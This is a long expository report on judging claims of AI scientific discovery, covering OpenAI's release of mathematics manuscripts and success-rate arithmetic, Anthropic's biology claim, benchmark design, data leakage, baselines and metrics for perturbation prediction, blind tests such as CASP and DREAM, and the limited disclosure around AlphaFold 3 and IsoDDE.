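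AGMAI published its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on 29 September, drawing on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. The group first asks laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. If laboratories continue, it asks them to include a set of disclosures with each result. OpenAI released *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* on 6 October with 722 manuscripts, and said it had drawn on the group's advice. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) analysed the release in *On mass-produced math*.

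| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's response on 6 October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | It called continued testing of its internal models important and said it was working to release this one |
| The prompts for each result | Prompts for ten results, by the count of Leech and colleagues |
| The model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) for each result, at least in summary | Ten summaries |
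| The time and estimated cost of each result | Estimates of computing use, averaging about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result |
| Formal proofs as far as possible | Lean versions of many proofs, with a promise of more |
| The number of comparable problems that the model failed to solve, and how the laboratory chose the problems | Statistics on attempts, with a total of about 4,000 problems |
| A repository that no AI laboratory controls | OpenAI's own repository on the website GitHub, while it explores community-hosted alternatives |

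The number of attempts is the most valuable of these disclosures for judging the system, because the 722 manuscripts alone do not show how often the model fails. The evidence about human help is weaker. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers*, OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The repository identifies two exceptions to the standard procedure, one of which a person edited for readability. A uniform procedure is easier to interpret than a long collaboration, but a single prompt can contain anything from a bare question to a detailed strategy. If only ten results come with prompts, outsiders cannot check how much guidance the model received for the rest.

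### From 372 results to a success rate

OpenAI sorted the 722 manuscripts into 372 groups of related results. If each group answers one of the 4,000 problems, the model's success rate is 372/4,000, or 9.3%. Counting manuscripts instead would overstate the rate at 18%, because a group contains about two manuscripts on average.

The 9.3% includes partial answers. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and solutions of special cases for another 27%. Counting only the roughly 234 full solutions lowers the rate to 5.9%.

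The rate falls further if only machine-checked results count. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the 372, about 156 results, came with a complete Lean certificate, which is 3.9% of the problems tried. Other counts of the same release differ because they use other units. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) gives 162 manuscripts with a main result checked in Lean, or 22% of all 722. In November, Xena put the share of papers with some Lean code, a weaker standard, at around 45%. For around 38 of 290 theorems with code, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem.

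If the other 252 theorems in the November count all answered different problems, the machine-checked rate would be 6.3% rather than 3.9%. Such a rise would not mean that the model had become better at mathematics, because the rate depends partly on how much formalisation OpenAI has finished, and OpenAI had promised to keep adding formal proofs. The rate is also provisional, since Leech and colleagues wrote in October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In November the Xena post noted that many of the papers had still not been through all its tests, though the blogger had no reason to expect failures.

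Results without Lean code are less certain. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes the repository's warning that some of them "could have issues". OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof, within a day of releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), one sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Even if each belonged to a different group, removing them would lower the 9.3% by less than a tenth of a percentage point. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had also counted 14 papers that needed repairs, which they call normal in frontier mathematics. The 3 withdrawn manuscripts and these 14 papers make up 2.4% of the release, but this is not an error rate, because specialists had not yet checked all the others.

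Chance affects the success rate less than these choices about what to count. For 4,000 problems, the 95% confidence interval around a 9.3% rate is about 8.4% to 10.2%, whereas counting only machine-checked results lowers the rate by more than five points. The interval also assumes that the problems were a random sample from a larger collection, and people do not usually choose open problems at random. According to Leech and colleagues, the apparent proofs cover 90 of the 500 open problems in mathematics that AI systems ranked as most important. The model's rate on those 500 was therefore at least 18%, about twice its rate on the whole list.

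To confirm the 9.3%, an outsider would need:

- the full list of problems, including the failures, with the rule for choosing them and evidence that each was still open
- the number of attempts at each problem and the computing budget
- the prompts, and a record of any human help
- the rules for deciding what counts as solved and for sorting manuscripts into groups
- a specialist's check of every proof that has no complete Lean version.

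Confirming the 3.9% requires the same information about the 4,000 problems, because the denominator is the same. The specialist has less work, and only has to compile the code for about 156 results and compare each formal statement with the original problem. Neither check would show that the model could repeat the result, which would require running it again on the same or similar problems.

Failed attempts also add to the cost of each discovery. A successful result took an average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate costs between $100 and $1,000. If each of the 4,000 attempts took as long, the model used about 32 hours of computing per result, at a cost of roughly $1,100 to $11,000. The failed attempts may have been shorter or longer, so a laboratory has to report the total for all attempts to give a meaningful cost per discovery.

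### Comparisons between systems

Leech and colleagues note that the 9.3% success rate is well below the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. This gap does not show that the model became worse, because a company's success rate also depends on how hard its chosen problems are. The two rates are comparable only if the problems, the budget and the definition of success are the same.

Two efforts on the same problem can also be mistaken for a contest between AI systems. Alpöge and Buckmaster worked on Navier–Stokes as mathematicians with some help from AI agents, whereas OpenAI began after hearing rumours of a solution and devoted a very large computing budget to the problem. Which side finished first would be poor evidence of whose AI is better at mathematics, because the human contribution, the budget and the starting information all differed.

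### Slower checks in biology

Direct verification works so well in mathematics because it requires few resources. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) points out that in mathematics and program search, a computer can often check a candidate solution with negligible computation as soon as a model generates it. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and its result may only partly answer the question.

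An announcement by Anthropic on 23 September 2026 shows the difference. The company said it had opened a molecular biology laboratory earlier that year, where agents built on its AI model, Claude, read the literature and form hypotheses, and human scientists test the agents' reports by experiment. MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) describes the laboratory's first claimed discovery, a repeating pattern of DNA around a known enzyme, which a system of 950 agents identified after 21 hours. Anthropic said nobody had described this pattern before and compared it to the one that led to CRISPR, a gene-editing technology. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, adds that the DNA came from viruses.

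Some biologists objected angrily. One wrote in a widely shared post that finding clusters of strange genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the chief executive of the drugmaker Eli Lilly agreed. MIT Technology Review reports that critics also pointed to earlier work and accused Anthropic of exaggeration. The article grants that narrowing down a huge number of sequences has value in itself, but calls for clearer criteria for what counts as a discovery.

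Much of this dispute comes from treating several claims as one. Anyone with the DNA sequences can check by computer whether the pattern exists, almost as easily as checking a proof. Laboratory experiments are needed to find out whether it does anything useful. The comparison with CRISPR raised expectations about usefulness that the pattern's existence alone cannot support. CRISPR became important because researchers worked out what the system did and then learned to control it.

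In biology, it is harder to show that a pattern is new than to show that it exists. No program can certify that a finding is new in the way that Lean certifies a proof. A biologist has to search databases and papers for the pattern under any name that earlier researchers might have given it, and even then someone may have noticed it without publishing. The wording of the claim also determines which earlier work would refute it. Anthropic claimed that a pattern around a known enzyme was previously undescribed, which is much narrower than claiming to have discovered a new enzyme. Earlier work on the enzyme would refute the narrower claim only if it described the same pattern.

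The 950 agents and 21 hours measure effort (almost 20,000 agent-hours if every agent ran throughout) rather than autonomy or reliability. To judge how independently the agents worked, an outsider would need to know who chose the enzyme family and the sequences, what instructions the agents received, and who picked this pattern out of their reports. Because a single success is compatible with almost any success rate, the outsider could estimate the rate only by also knowing how many patterns the agents proposed, how many the scientists tested and how many held up.

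That rate matters more to a biologist than to a mathematician. A user has to check about 11 candidates for each success at 9.3%, and about 26 at 3.9%. The difference may be a few hours of processing if a computer does the checking, but it is more than a year of work if each check is a month-long laboratory experiment.

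## Choosing tasks, baselines and metrics, and keeping the answers unseen

A success rate depends on how hard the tasks are, so benchmark designers influence the score before any system runs. They choose the tasks, the split between training and test data, a baseline (a simple method that a new system should beat) and a metric. They also decide who may see the answers, because publishing a test makes it easier to check but also easier to cheat on.

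### What the tasks stand for

Ideally, a benchmark's tasks would be a random sample of the work that a claim covers. Researchers rarely have a list of that work to sample from, so they build tasks that resemble it. Two biology benchmarks from 2026 do this in opposite ways.

*GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) is an OpenAI benchmark with 129 problems in genetics and related fields. In one problem, the agent must use raw genetic screening results to estimate a couple's risk of conceiving a child with a recessive disease after one partner tested negative. Li and Ho simulated all the data, although the prompt describes them as coming from a real experiment. They argue that real data often allow several defensible analyses, so an agent could fail only because it chose a different cutoff from the benchmark's author. With simulated data, they can check that reasonable variations give the same answer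 and that plausible mistakes give a clearly different one. They concede that the problems lack the scale, gaps in documentation and oddities of real studies.

Simulation did not guarantee a correct answer key. Eleven outside specialists reviewed 84 candidate problems, and one specialist found that the key for a genetic-correlation problem came from a faulty version of a standard method. OpenAI corrected that problem and withdrew two others. The final benchmark includes 47 problems that no outside specialist reviewed.

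The other benchmark, *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), comes from the company Gamow Labs and has 20 tasks built from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. The agent sees what the scientists knew at a decision point and must commit to the next step. Graders mark its answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided. The tasks are realistic, but a laboratory's decision is not always the best one, so an agent that proposed a better experiment could lose marks.

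Both companies also made tasks harder after seeing how models did on them. Gamow Labs reworks tasks that a model passes trivially, and OpenAI used its own GPT models to find weak problems. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, uses only 40 of the 70 questions in the physics benchmark CritPt v2, because seven leading models solved the other 30 in every attempt. Hard questions separate the best models, but the resulting score doesn't measure how often a model succeeds at ordinary research. A model that scores 30% might do most routine analyses correctly.

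Selecting tasks that one model fails can also put that model at a disadvantage. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) raises this possibility for the GPT models, but replies that rival models at best matched the corresponding GPT model at the time of release. This comparison does not measure the bias, because the GPT models might have led by more on problems selected another way.

### Splitting the data

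Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in every field they surveyed, and much of it arises when researchers split their data into training and test sets. In the binding example, chemists might have made the 200 compounds in families, each built around one core structure. A random split would put members of the same family in both sets. The program could then score well by recognising the family, but fail on compounds from a new family.

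| Route | How the answer gets through | Usual safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Similar molecules | Training and test compounds share a core structure, or scaffold | A scaffold split, which keeps each family on one side |
| Related proteins | Proteins with a common ancestor often have similar sequences, shapes and functions | Keep similar sequences on one side |
| Shared patients | Scans or cells from one patient are in both sets | Assign whole patients to one side |
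| Shared laboratories | The program recognises equipment or handling that happens to go with an answer | Hold out a whole laboratory |
| Early processing | Researchers select variables or rescale values on all the data before splitting them | Fit every step on the training data alone |
| Published answers | A paper, database or website contains the key | Use unpublished answers and block internet access |
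| Repeated scoring | Developers adjust a system after each score on the hidden set | Limit submissions and use a final set only once |

Single-cell perturbation prediction shows how much the split can matter. A perturbation is a deliberate change to a cell, such as switching off a gene or adding a drug, and the cell responds by changing the activity of other genes. Laboratories can measure these responses in many thousands of individual cells but cannot afford to test every gene, drug and combination, so developers train models to predict the responses to untested perturbations.

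In *VCBench*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine such models and baselines, first on cancer cell lines held out at random and then on held-out lines that differed more from the training lines. They judged similarity from untreated cells only, so that the responses to be predicted could not influence the split. The predicted and measured lists of the 50 most affected genes overlapped 21% less on the more distant lines than on the random split, but the correlation between predicted and measured changes fell by only 3%.

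Gene combinations can also differ in how new they are to a model. The models got the direction of the strongest changes wrong about 36% of the time when neither gene in a pair had appeared in the training data, and about 23% of the time when both had appeared, but never together. A benchmark that reports one score for "unseen combinations" hides this difference.

The right split depends on the claim. A random split is fair for a laboratory that will keep using the same cell lines, but it is too easy for a claim about new patients. *BenchMake* (Barnard, 2025) offers a program that selects the most extreme examples in a dataset as the test set. Barnard tried it on 41,127 molecules tested against HIV. On one measure of the difference between training and test data, where 0 means identical, the established scaffold split scored 0.0096, a random split 0.01 and BenchMake's split 2.99. The measure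 compares simple distributions of features, so the low score does not prove that the scaffold split is useless. A test made of extreme cases measures how well a model performs on unusual examples and may understate its performance on typical ones. BenchMake always selects the same examples from the same data, which helps other researchers repeat a test but also lets a developer work out the test set for any public dataset.

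### A baseline that was hard to beat

The best-known dispute about perturbation prediction began with a choice of baseline. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five foundation models and two other deep-learning models. Foundation models learn general patterns from large collections of cells before researchers adapt them to a task.

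Their first test used an experiment in which biologists had activated 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in a line of cancer cells. The models trained on all the single genes and 62 of the pairs, then predicted the results for the other 62. The researchers repeated this with five random divisions of the pairs. They measured error as the distance between predicted and observed activity of the 1,000 most active genes.

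The main baseline simply added the two single effects together:

predicted activity (A and B) = activity after A + activity after B − activity in untreated cells

The baseline adds the changes caused by each perturbation alone. If a gene's activity on a logarithmic scale is 5 in untreated cells, 6 after perturbation A and 4.5 after perturbation B, the baseline predicts 5.5 for both together. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this baseline.

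Biologists are often most interested in the exceptions, where two changes together have an effect that the sum of their separate effects does not predict. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested about 124,000 combinations of a pair of changes and a measured gene, and found these interactions in 5,035 of them, or about 4%. None of the models found interactions better than a "no change" baseline. That baseline always predicts the gene activity of untreated cells, so it flags an interaction wherever the sum predicts a large effect.

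The second test used three other datasets and measured how well models predicted the effects of perturbing single genes that had not been perturbed in the training data. One baseline always predicted the average response in the training data. The other was a linear model, which represents each gene and each perturbation as a short list of numbers and predicts a response from weighted products of the two. None of the deep-learning models in this test consistently beat either baseline. A linear model pretrained on a separate perturbation dataset made the best predictions.

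To avoid handicapping the models, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the original developers to review the code. When the developers of one model sent a correction that made its results worse, the team kept the version that performed better. They also suggest why earlier papers had been more favourable. The linear model that the developers of the foundation model scGPT used for comparison seems to have predicted no change for any unseen perturbation, which made it easy to beat. Their own study is limited mainly by its use of only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines.

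### The verdict under other metrics

Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, replied that the problem was mainly the metrics. They used 14 datasets and 13 metrics, and tested the metrics before the models. They compared how each metric scored a positive control, which stands in for a very good prediction, and a negative control, which has no information about the particular perturbation. A well-calibrated metric gives the two clearly different scores.

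Average squared error and the usual correlation often failed this check. Metrics that give more weight to the affected genes, or that rank predictions, were more consistent. Under those metrics, the deep-learning models beat the average, no-change and linear baselines, but they beat the additive baseline only in some cases.

Two properties of the data can make a common metric fail. First, *Needles in the Haystack* points out that only a tiny fraction of genes respond meaningfully to a perturbation. If 50 of 10,000 genes respond, a prediction of no change is right about the other 9,950. Second, many perturbations can share an effect, such as slowing the cell's growth. A model that predicts only this shared effect can get a high correlation even if it predicts nothing specific to the gene in question. Across ten datasets, *Systema* found that simple averages did about as well as established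 models.

The two studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Miller and colleagues claim only that the models occasionally beat the additive baseline, which was the hardest to beat in the first study's test of gene pairs. Their method of choosing metrics has the advantage that the controls, not the models' ranking, determine which metric passes. But they chose this method after the unfavourable results were known, and they have an interest in the outcome. Miller heads machine learning at Shift Bioscience, which presents the result as evidence that these models can help find drug targets.

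Larger comparisons have since supported the idea that the metric matters, but they have not identified a single best method. In *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, Li, You and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods on 25 datasets with 24 metrics. When they scored predictions of overall gene activity after perturbing unseen single genes, correlations exceeded 0.95 on most datasets, the models differed little, and perturbations with small effects looked easiest to predict. When they scored predictions of the change from untreated cells, perturbations with large effects looked easiest. No method worked consistently across cell types.

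Mao and colleagues show that a single metric can miss important differences between models. For drugs with unfamiliar structures, two models predicted the direction of change correctly for about 81% of the affected genes, but the changes they predicted were on average less than 30% of the real size. A linear baseline got the overall size about right but the direction right only 49% of the time, no better than chance. The two models would be more useful to a biologist who wants to know which genes a drug turns up or down, but neither they nor the baseline would reliably estimate how strongly a drug affects a given gene.

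*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the wider field, similarly describes the dispute as unsettled and calls for metrics based on the intended use. For instance, a laboratory that can follow up 50 genes should look at how many of the top 50 predictions are right. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) point out in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, slides for an industry workshop, that scoring only the most affected genes leaves out unaffected genes, so the score cannot penalise false alarms.

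A metric can also become a training target. *Diversity by Design*, a 2025 paper that proposed giving the affected genes more weight, reports that training on the weighted error improved the models. A test that scored only this weighted error would favour models trained on it, so a benchmark needs at least one metric that nobody used for training.

### Fixing the rules before the test

With 24 metrics available, a developer who picks one after seeing the results can probably make their system look good. Even the details of a single metric can change which method ranks first. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on six datasets, each divided in five ways, and varied the number of affected genes scored. On a metric called precision, the method that ranked first with 50 genes lost its lead in 26 of the 30 comparisons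 when up to 4,000 were scored. On the three other metrics, the top method changed in at most a third of the comparisons.

They traced part of the instability to a flaw in the scoring procedure. Many models predict one average cell per perturbation, whereas the experiment measures many cells. Evaluators copy the prediction to match the number of measured cells, and a statistical test then treats the copies as independent cells. With 100 copies and 100 untreated cells, the test statistic becomes about 7.6 times as large, although the copies contain no new information. A value of 0.5, which is not significant, becomes 3.8, which looks like strong evidence. In the comparison, 67.1% of the predicted effects passed the significance threshold, including some minuscule ones. When Panagopoulos and colleagues limited the scoring to small numbers of genes, a random forest supplied with a public catalogue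 of gene functions performed best overall, ahead of the deep-learning and linear models. A random forest is an older machine-learning method that combines many decision trees.

Writing the rules down early would have prevented developers from picking a convenient number of genes, but it would also have locked in the faulty procedure. Organisers can avoid this by first running the whole scoring procedure on positive and negative controls, and freezing it only when the results make sense. They should then freeze the split, the baselines, the main metric, the number of runs and the treatment of failed runs. Researchers can still report other metrics if they say which ones they added later.

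GeneBench-Pro follows much of this advice. Li and Ho set the accepted range for every answer in advance, and a run passes only if all its answers fall within range. Most models had ten attempts at each problem, but Claude Opus and the Pro versions of the GPT models had five. Fewer than 1% of runs ended in technical failures, and Li and Ho excluded them. LabBench gave each agent only one run per task. Its two leaders scored 40.8% and 40.5%, with 95% intervals of about 34% to 48% and 33% to 49%, so these results cannot show which is better.

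### Publishing a test or keeping it unseen

Outsiders need to see a test to find its errors, but developers who see it can train on the answers. No arrangement removes this conflict, and the common ones make different trade-offs.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Every task, answer and score | Models may train on the answers, by accident or on purpose |
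| Partial release | The quality of the sample tasks | The sample may differ from the hidden tasks |
| Third-party custody | Scores from a tester that did not build the systems | Outsiders have to trust the custodian, and the author of the test still knows the answers |
| Encrypted or hashed answers | That nobody changed the answers during the test | It does not show that the answers are right, and it ends when they come out |
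| Split by date | Everything, if the newer data are public | New answers may resemble old ones, and a model's training date may be unclear |
| Critical assessment | Predictions, answers and scores, after the event | It needs a supply of unpublished results, and each set works only once |

Edison Scientific released all of LABBench2, a set of 1,892 biology tasks unrelated to Gamow Labs' LabBench. Researchers can inspect and reuse every task, but a later model may score well partly because it has memorized the answers.

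A partial release works best if the public sample resembles the hidden tasks. Artificial Analysis published part of its knowledge test, choosing the questions so that models would score about the same on the public and private parts. If a model later does much better on the public part, its developer has probably trained on those questions or on copies of them.

An organiser can use hashing to commit to the answers without showing them. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. The organiser publishes the hash before the test and the file afterwards, and anyone can then recompute the hash to confirm that the file is the same. Alternatively, the organiser can publish an encrypted file first and the key later. A developer could work out a short answer such as "yes" by hashing "yes" and "no" and seeing which matched the published hash, so the organiser should add a long random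 string to short answers before hashing them.

A split by date tests a model on results that appeared after its training ended. This takes little effort, but the date on a database entry can be misleading. The result may have been posted as a preprint months earlier, or the entry may be a protein whose close relative has been public for years. An agent with internet access can also look up answers published after its model was trained.

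### How CASP and DREAM run blind tests

A critical assessment avoids most of these problems by asking for predictions before the answers are public. CASP has done this for protein structures every two years since 1994, in roughly these steps:

1. The organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures they have just solved or expect to solve soon. The laboratories agree to keep the structures private for the time being.
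2. Over several months, the organisers post the amino-acid sequences of these proteins.
3. Automated servers have about three days to return a prediction, and teams that include people have about three weeks. A team can submit up to five models of each protein and has to say which it considers the best.
4. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory structures. They see a number in place of each team's name.
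5. The organisers discuss the results with the participants at a conference and publish the predictions and scores.

One of the main scores, GDT_TS, averages the percentages of the protein's residues that the prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. (A residue is one unit of the protein chain, and an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.) AlphaFold2 reached a median of 92.4 out of 100 in 2020. Google DeepMind released the code the following July, so CASP had established how well the system worked months before outsiders could run it.

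CASP tests predictions, however, and does not rerun the software behind them. A team may combine several programs with expert judgement, in which case its score measures their combined performance. Each round has only about a hundred targets, drawn from the proteins whose structures laboratories chose to study and managed to solve, and these may not represent proteins in general.

The DREAM Challenges, which began in 2006, cover many kinds of biomedical question and usually start from an unpublished dataset. The organisers divide it into three parts. Teams receive the first part with its answers and train on it. They use the second for a limited number of trial submissions, which appear on a leaderboard. The organisers keep the third for the final score. In some challenges, teams submit software that the organisers run themselves, which also allows them to use patient data that participants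 are not allowed to see. The organisers resample the test data to check whether the leading team is really ahead or tied with others. Winners usually have to supply their code and a description of their method.

The limit on trial submissions matters because every score reveals something about the answers. Suppose a team classifies 185 of the 200 compounds correctly, for a score of 92.5%. If it changes one prediction and the score rises to 93%, it has learned the answer for that compound, and 200 such trials would reveal every answer. DREAM's third dataset protects the final score from this. But a single dataset often comes from a few laboratories, so the winning method may not work as well elsewhere. A challenge also shows only what the teams that entered could do in the time available.

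### Who holds the answers

A secret test can be trusted only if the people who hold its questions and answers can be trusted. One example is FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI announced in November 2024. A month later, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, when earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch AI then disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this.

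Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open, and it arranged to withhold the solutions to a set of 50 problems from OpenAI. When it tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. The gap between this score and OpenAI's does not prove that OpenAI had trained on the answers, because the public version differed from the one OpenAI had tested, OpenAI may have used more computing power, and the benchmark had grown from 180 problems to 290. The episode did show that readers learn little from the label "held-out" unless the organisers say who has no access to the solutions.

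OpenAI has disclosed that it published 10 of GeneBench-Pro's 129 problems in full, assigned 50 to Artificial Analysis for independent testing and kept the other 69. Having Artificial Analysis hold the 50 problems can keep them from other developers and ensure that all models run under the same conditions. But it cannot show that OpenAI's own models had no advantage, because OpenAI wrote the problems and knows all the answers.

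It is also unclear how far this arrangement has progressed. The paper, dated 30 June 2026, says that Artificial Analysis had received the 50 problems, but the announcement of the same date says this will happen "in the near future". GeneBench-Pro is not among the tests listed in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes the methods behind the October version of its index. OpenAI favoured relatively difficult problems when it selected the 50, and most models did worse on them than on the full set. Any score from Artificial Analysis would therefore not be directly comparable with the 28.7% that OpenAI reports for its GPT-5.6 Sol on all 129.

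Third parties already commonly hold the test material for general models. Private questions or held-out answers now account for 60% of the Artificial Analysis index, but the private test makes up only 10 of the 25 percentage points in its science category.

Gamow Labs keeps all 20 LabBench tasks private, which makes contamination unlikely but prevents outsiders from judging whether the criteria are fair. Every agent failed the same 182 of the 406 criteria, including all 13 about which experiment should come first. To find out whether those criteria were hard or unreasonable, Reilly and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a one-sentence hint for each of five central decisions that every agent had got wrong. It then got all five right. One hint was to rank first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a bystander, and the model's score on that task rose from 4 to 15 out of 20.

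The hints are good evidence that it was possible to get those five decisions right. They are weaker evidence about the other criteria, which were written by people who knew the answers. Gamow Labs also offers to produce similar tasks in large numbers for partners, so it gains if AI developers believe their models need such data. An outside biologist with access to the tasks, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary, could check the criteria without making them public.

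First Proof, a mathematics test from February 2026, kept its answers secret for only about a week. Eleven mathematicians, including Hairer, posted ten questions from their own research that they had already solved. They published encrypted solutions and released the key on a date they had announced. Anyone could attempt the questions before then and read the solutions afterwards.

The short deadline left little time for answers to leak, but a sketch of the proof for one question had already been public on Hairer's website. Encryption also did not control how people used their models. OpenAI tried all ten questions with an internal model and some human involvement. It first thought that at least six of its answers were probably right, then lowered that to five. With only ten questions, even five undisputed correct answers would be compatible with an underlying success rate of about 24% to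 76%.

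## Testing closed models

A held-out test set hides the answers from the developer, but someone still has to run the system on it. The owner of a closed model decides who may do that, on which inputs and for how long. AlphaFold 3 and its successor IsoDDE, which predict molecular structures, show how much those decisions matter.

### AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind and its spin-off Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. AlphaFold 2 had predicted the shapes of proteins, and AlphaFold 3 also predicted how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. DeepMind had released the code for AlphaFold 2, but the AlphaFold 3 paper came with pseudocode (a description of the algorithm that a computer cannot run) and a web server for non-commercial use.

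Within a week, ten scientists sent *Nature* a letter of protest. In *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues complained that the server allowed only ten predictions a day and did not accept new drug-like molecules, although predictions for them were one of the paper's central claims. They expected that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months. One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. More than 1,000 scientists had signed the letter by the end of May, according to *AlphaFold 3 Angst*, an article in the biotechnology magazine GEN.

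The server's daily limit on predictions was a smaller obstacle than its restrictions on which molecules could be tested, which extra accounts could not get around. DeepMind soon raised the limit to 20, and a reader who commented on Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* calculated that a dozen students with accounts could run about 7,000 predictions a month.

*Nature*'s editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch that the journal weighs several factors, including biosecurity, when it decides on code, and that it accepts alternatives such as pseudocode. Biosecurity was a weak reason in this case, because the companies had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the marginal risks, according to John Jumper, a senior author of the paper, as reported by GEN. *Nature* also argued in an editorial that most of the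 world's research is privately funded and never goes through peer review, so journals should work with companies to get more of it reviewed.

The critics replied that this creates a double standard, because journals expect academics to supply their code. The genomicist Anshul Kundaje called the paper "an advertisement". Few critics denied that a company may keep its methods secret. Wankowicz and colleagues wrote that the paper's level of disclosure would have suited an announcement on a company website. The ASBMB opinion article *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* suggested a preprint or blog post until the materials were ready.

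After more than 500 people signed the letter, the companies promised to release the model for academic use within six months. They did so on 11 November 2024, according to an update to Isomorphic Labs' *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules*. Academics could download the code but had to apply for the weights, and could not use either commercially. *Addendum* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024), a note attached to the original paper, describes the release as "inference code", which runs a trained model but does not train a new one.

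An outsider had already tested AlphaFold 3 without the code. In *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, Elofsson (2025) describes entering the web server's predictions in the 2024 round of CASP. For single protein domains, AlphaFold 3 averaged 87.1 out of 100 on GDT_TS, against about 85.5 for methods based on AlphaFold 2. On protein complexes, it averaged 0.53 on DockQ, against 0.46 for a standard version of AlphaFold 2. DockQ measures, from 0 to 1, how well a predicted contact between molecules matches the real one. The difference on complexes disappeared when another team had AlphaFold 2 generate many more candidate structures.

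This result was independent and blind, and it was more modest than the publicity around the new model suggested. But it covered little of what was new about AlphaFold 3. The server did not accept the small molecules in the test, so Elofsson had to run it with the most similar molecule on its list and then put the correct one in the same position. He also submitted these predictions in the wrong file format, so CASP never officially scored them.

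Other teams built similar open systems. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-2 in 2025, which also predicts how strongly a drug binds to a protein. OpenFold3, a reconstruction of AlphaFold 3 by a consortium under Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University, followed in October 2025 and is free for commercial use. In Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*, Wankowicz says that earlier reconstructions came close to the original but were "not super precise". Woody Sherman, who chairs the OpenFold executive committee, blames the shortfall on technical settings the original developers never wrote down. The published description was therefore enough to build a similar system, but not to reproduce the original.

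### IsoDDE

Isomorphic Labs released even less about its next system, a "drug design engine" called IsoDDE. On 10 February 2026 it published a 27-page technical report with many benchmark results and little about the method, and it gave the public no access to the system. Clinical Laboratory International's *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine* lists the main figures.

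| Test | IsoDDE | Comparison | Origin of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs N' Poses, hardest cases: fit of a small molecule to a protein | 50% success | AlphaFold 3: 23.3% | Public |
| 334 antibody–antigen complexes | 39% at high accuracy | AlphaFold 3: 17%; Boltz-2: 2% | Isomorphic Labs |
| FEP+ 4: strength of binding | Correlation 0.85 | Physics-based method: 0.78 | Public |
| OpenFE: strength of binding | Correlation 0.73 | Physics-based method: 0.72 | Public |
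| CASP16: strength of binding | Correlation 0.75 | Next best: 0.65 | Public |

Outsiders can check part of the comparison column by running AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2 on the public tests, but they can't check the IsoDDE column or even recompute its scores. The archive record of Isomorphic Labs' *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026) holds one PDF and no predictions, data or code. The supplement to the much-criticised AlphaFold 3 paper did include the model's predictions for PoseBusters, a public test of how small molecules fit proteins, so readers could at least recompute that score.

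Isomorphic Labs (2026) calls the CASP16 task a blind prediction task. It was blind for the teams that entered in 2024, but CASP had published its results by the time of the IsoDDE report.

Scientists in the field were still impressed. In Scientific American's *'An AlphaFold 4'—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off's exclusive new AI*, AlQuraishi calls IsoDDE "a major advance" and praises its success with molecules very different from its training data, but adds that "we know nothing of the details". Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at Takeda Pharmaceuticals, pointed out that the company had tried to get access to drugmakers' private structures, but nobody outside the company knows how much such data contributed. It could have contributed a lot. Only about 2% of the structures in the public training databases include druglike molecules, according to Robin Röhm, whose company Apheris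 helps drugmakers train OpenFold3 on their own data. Gabriele Corso, a developer of Boltz-2, doubts that private data were essential, because his team is still making gains with public data.

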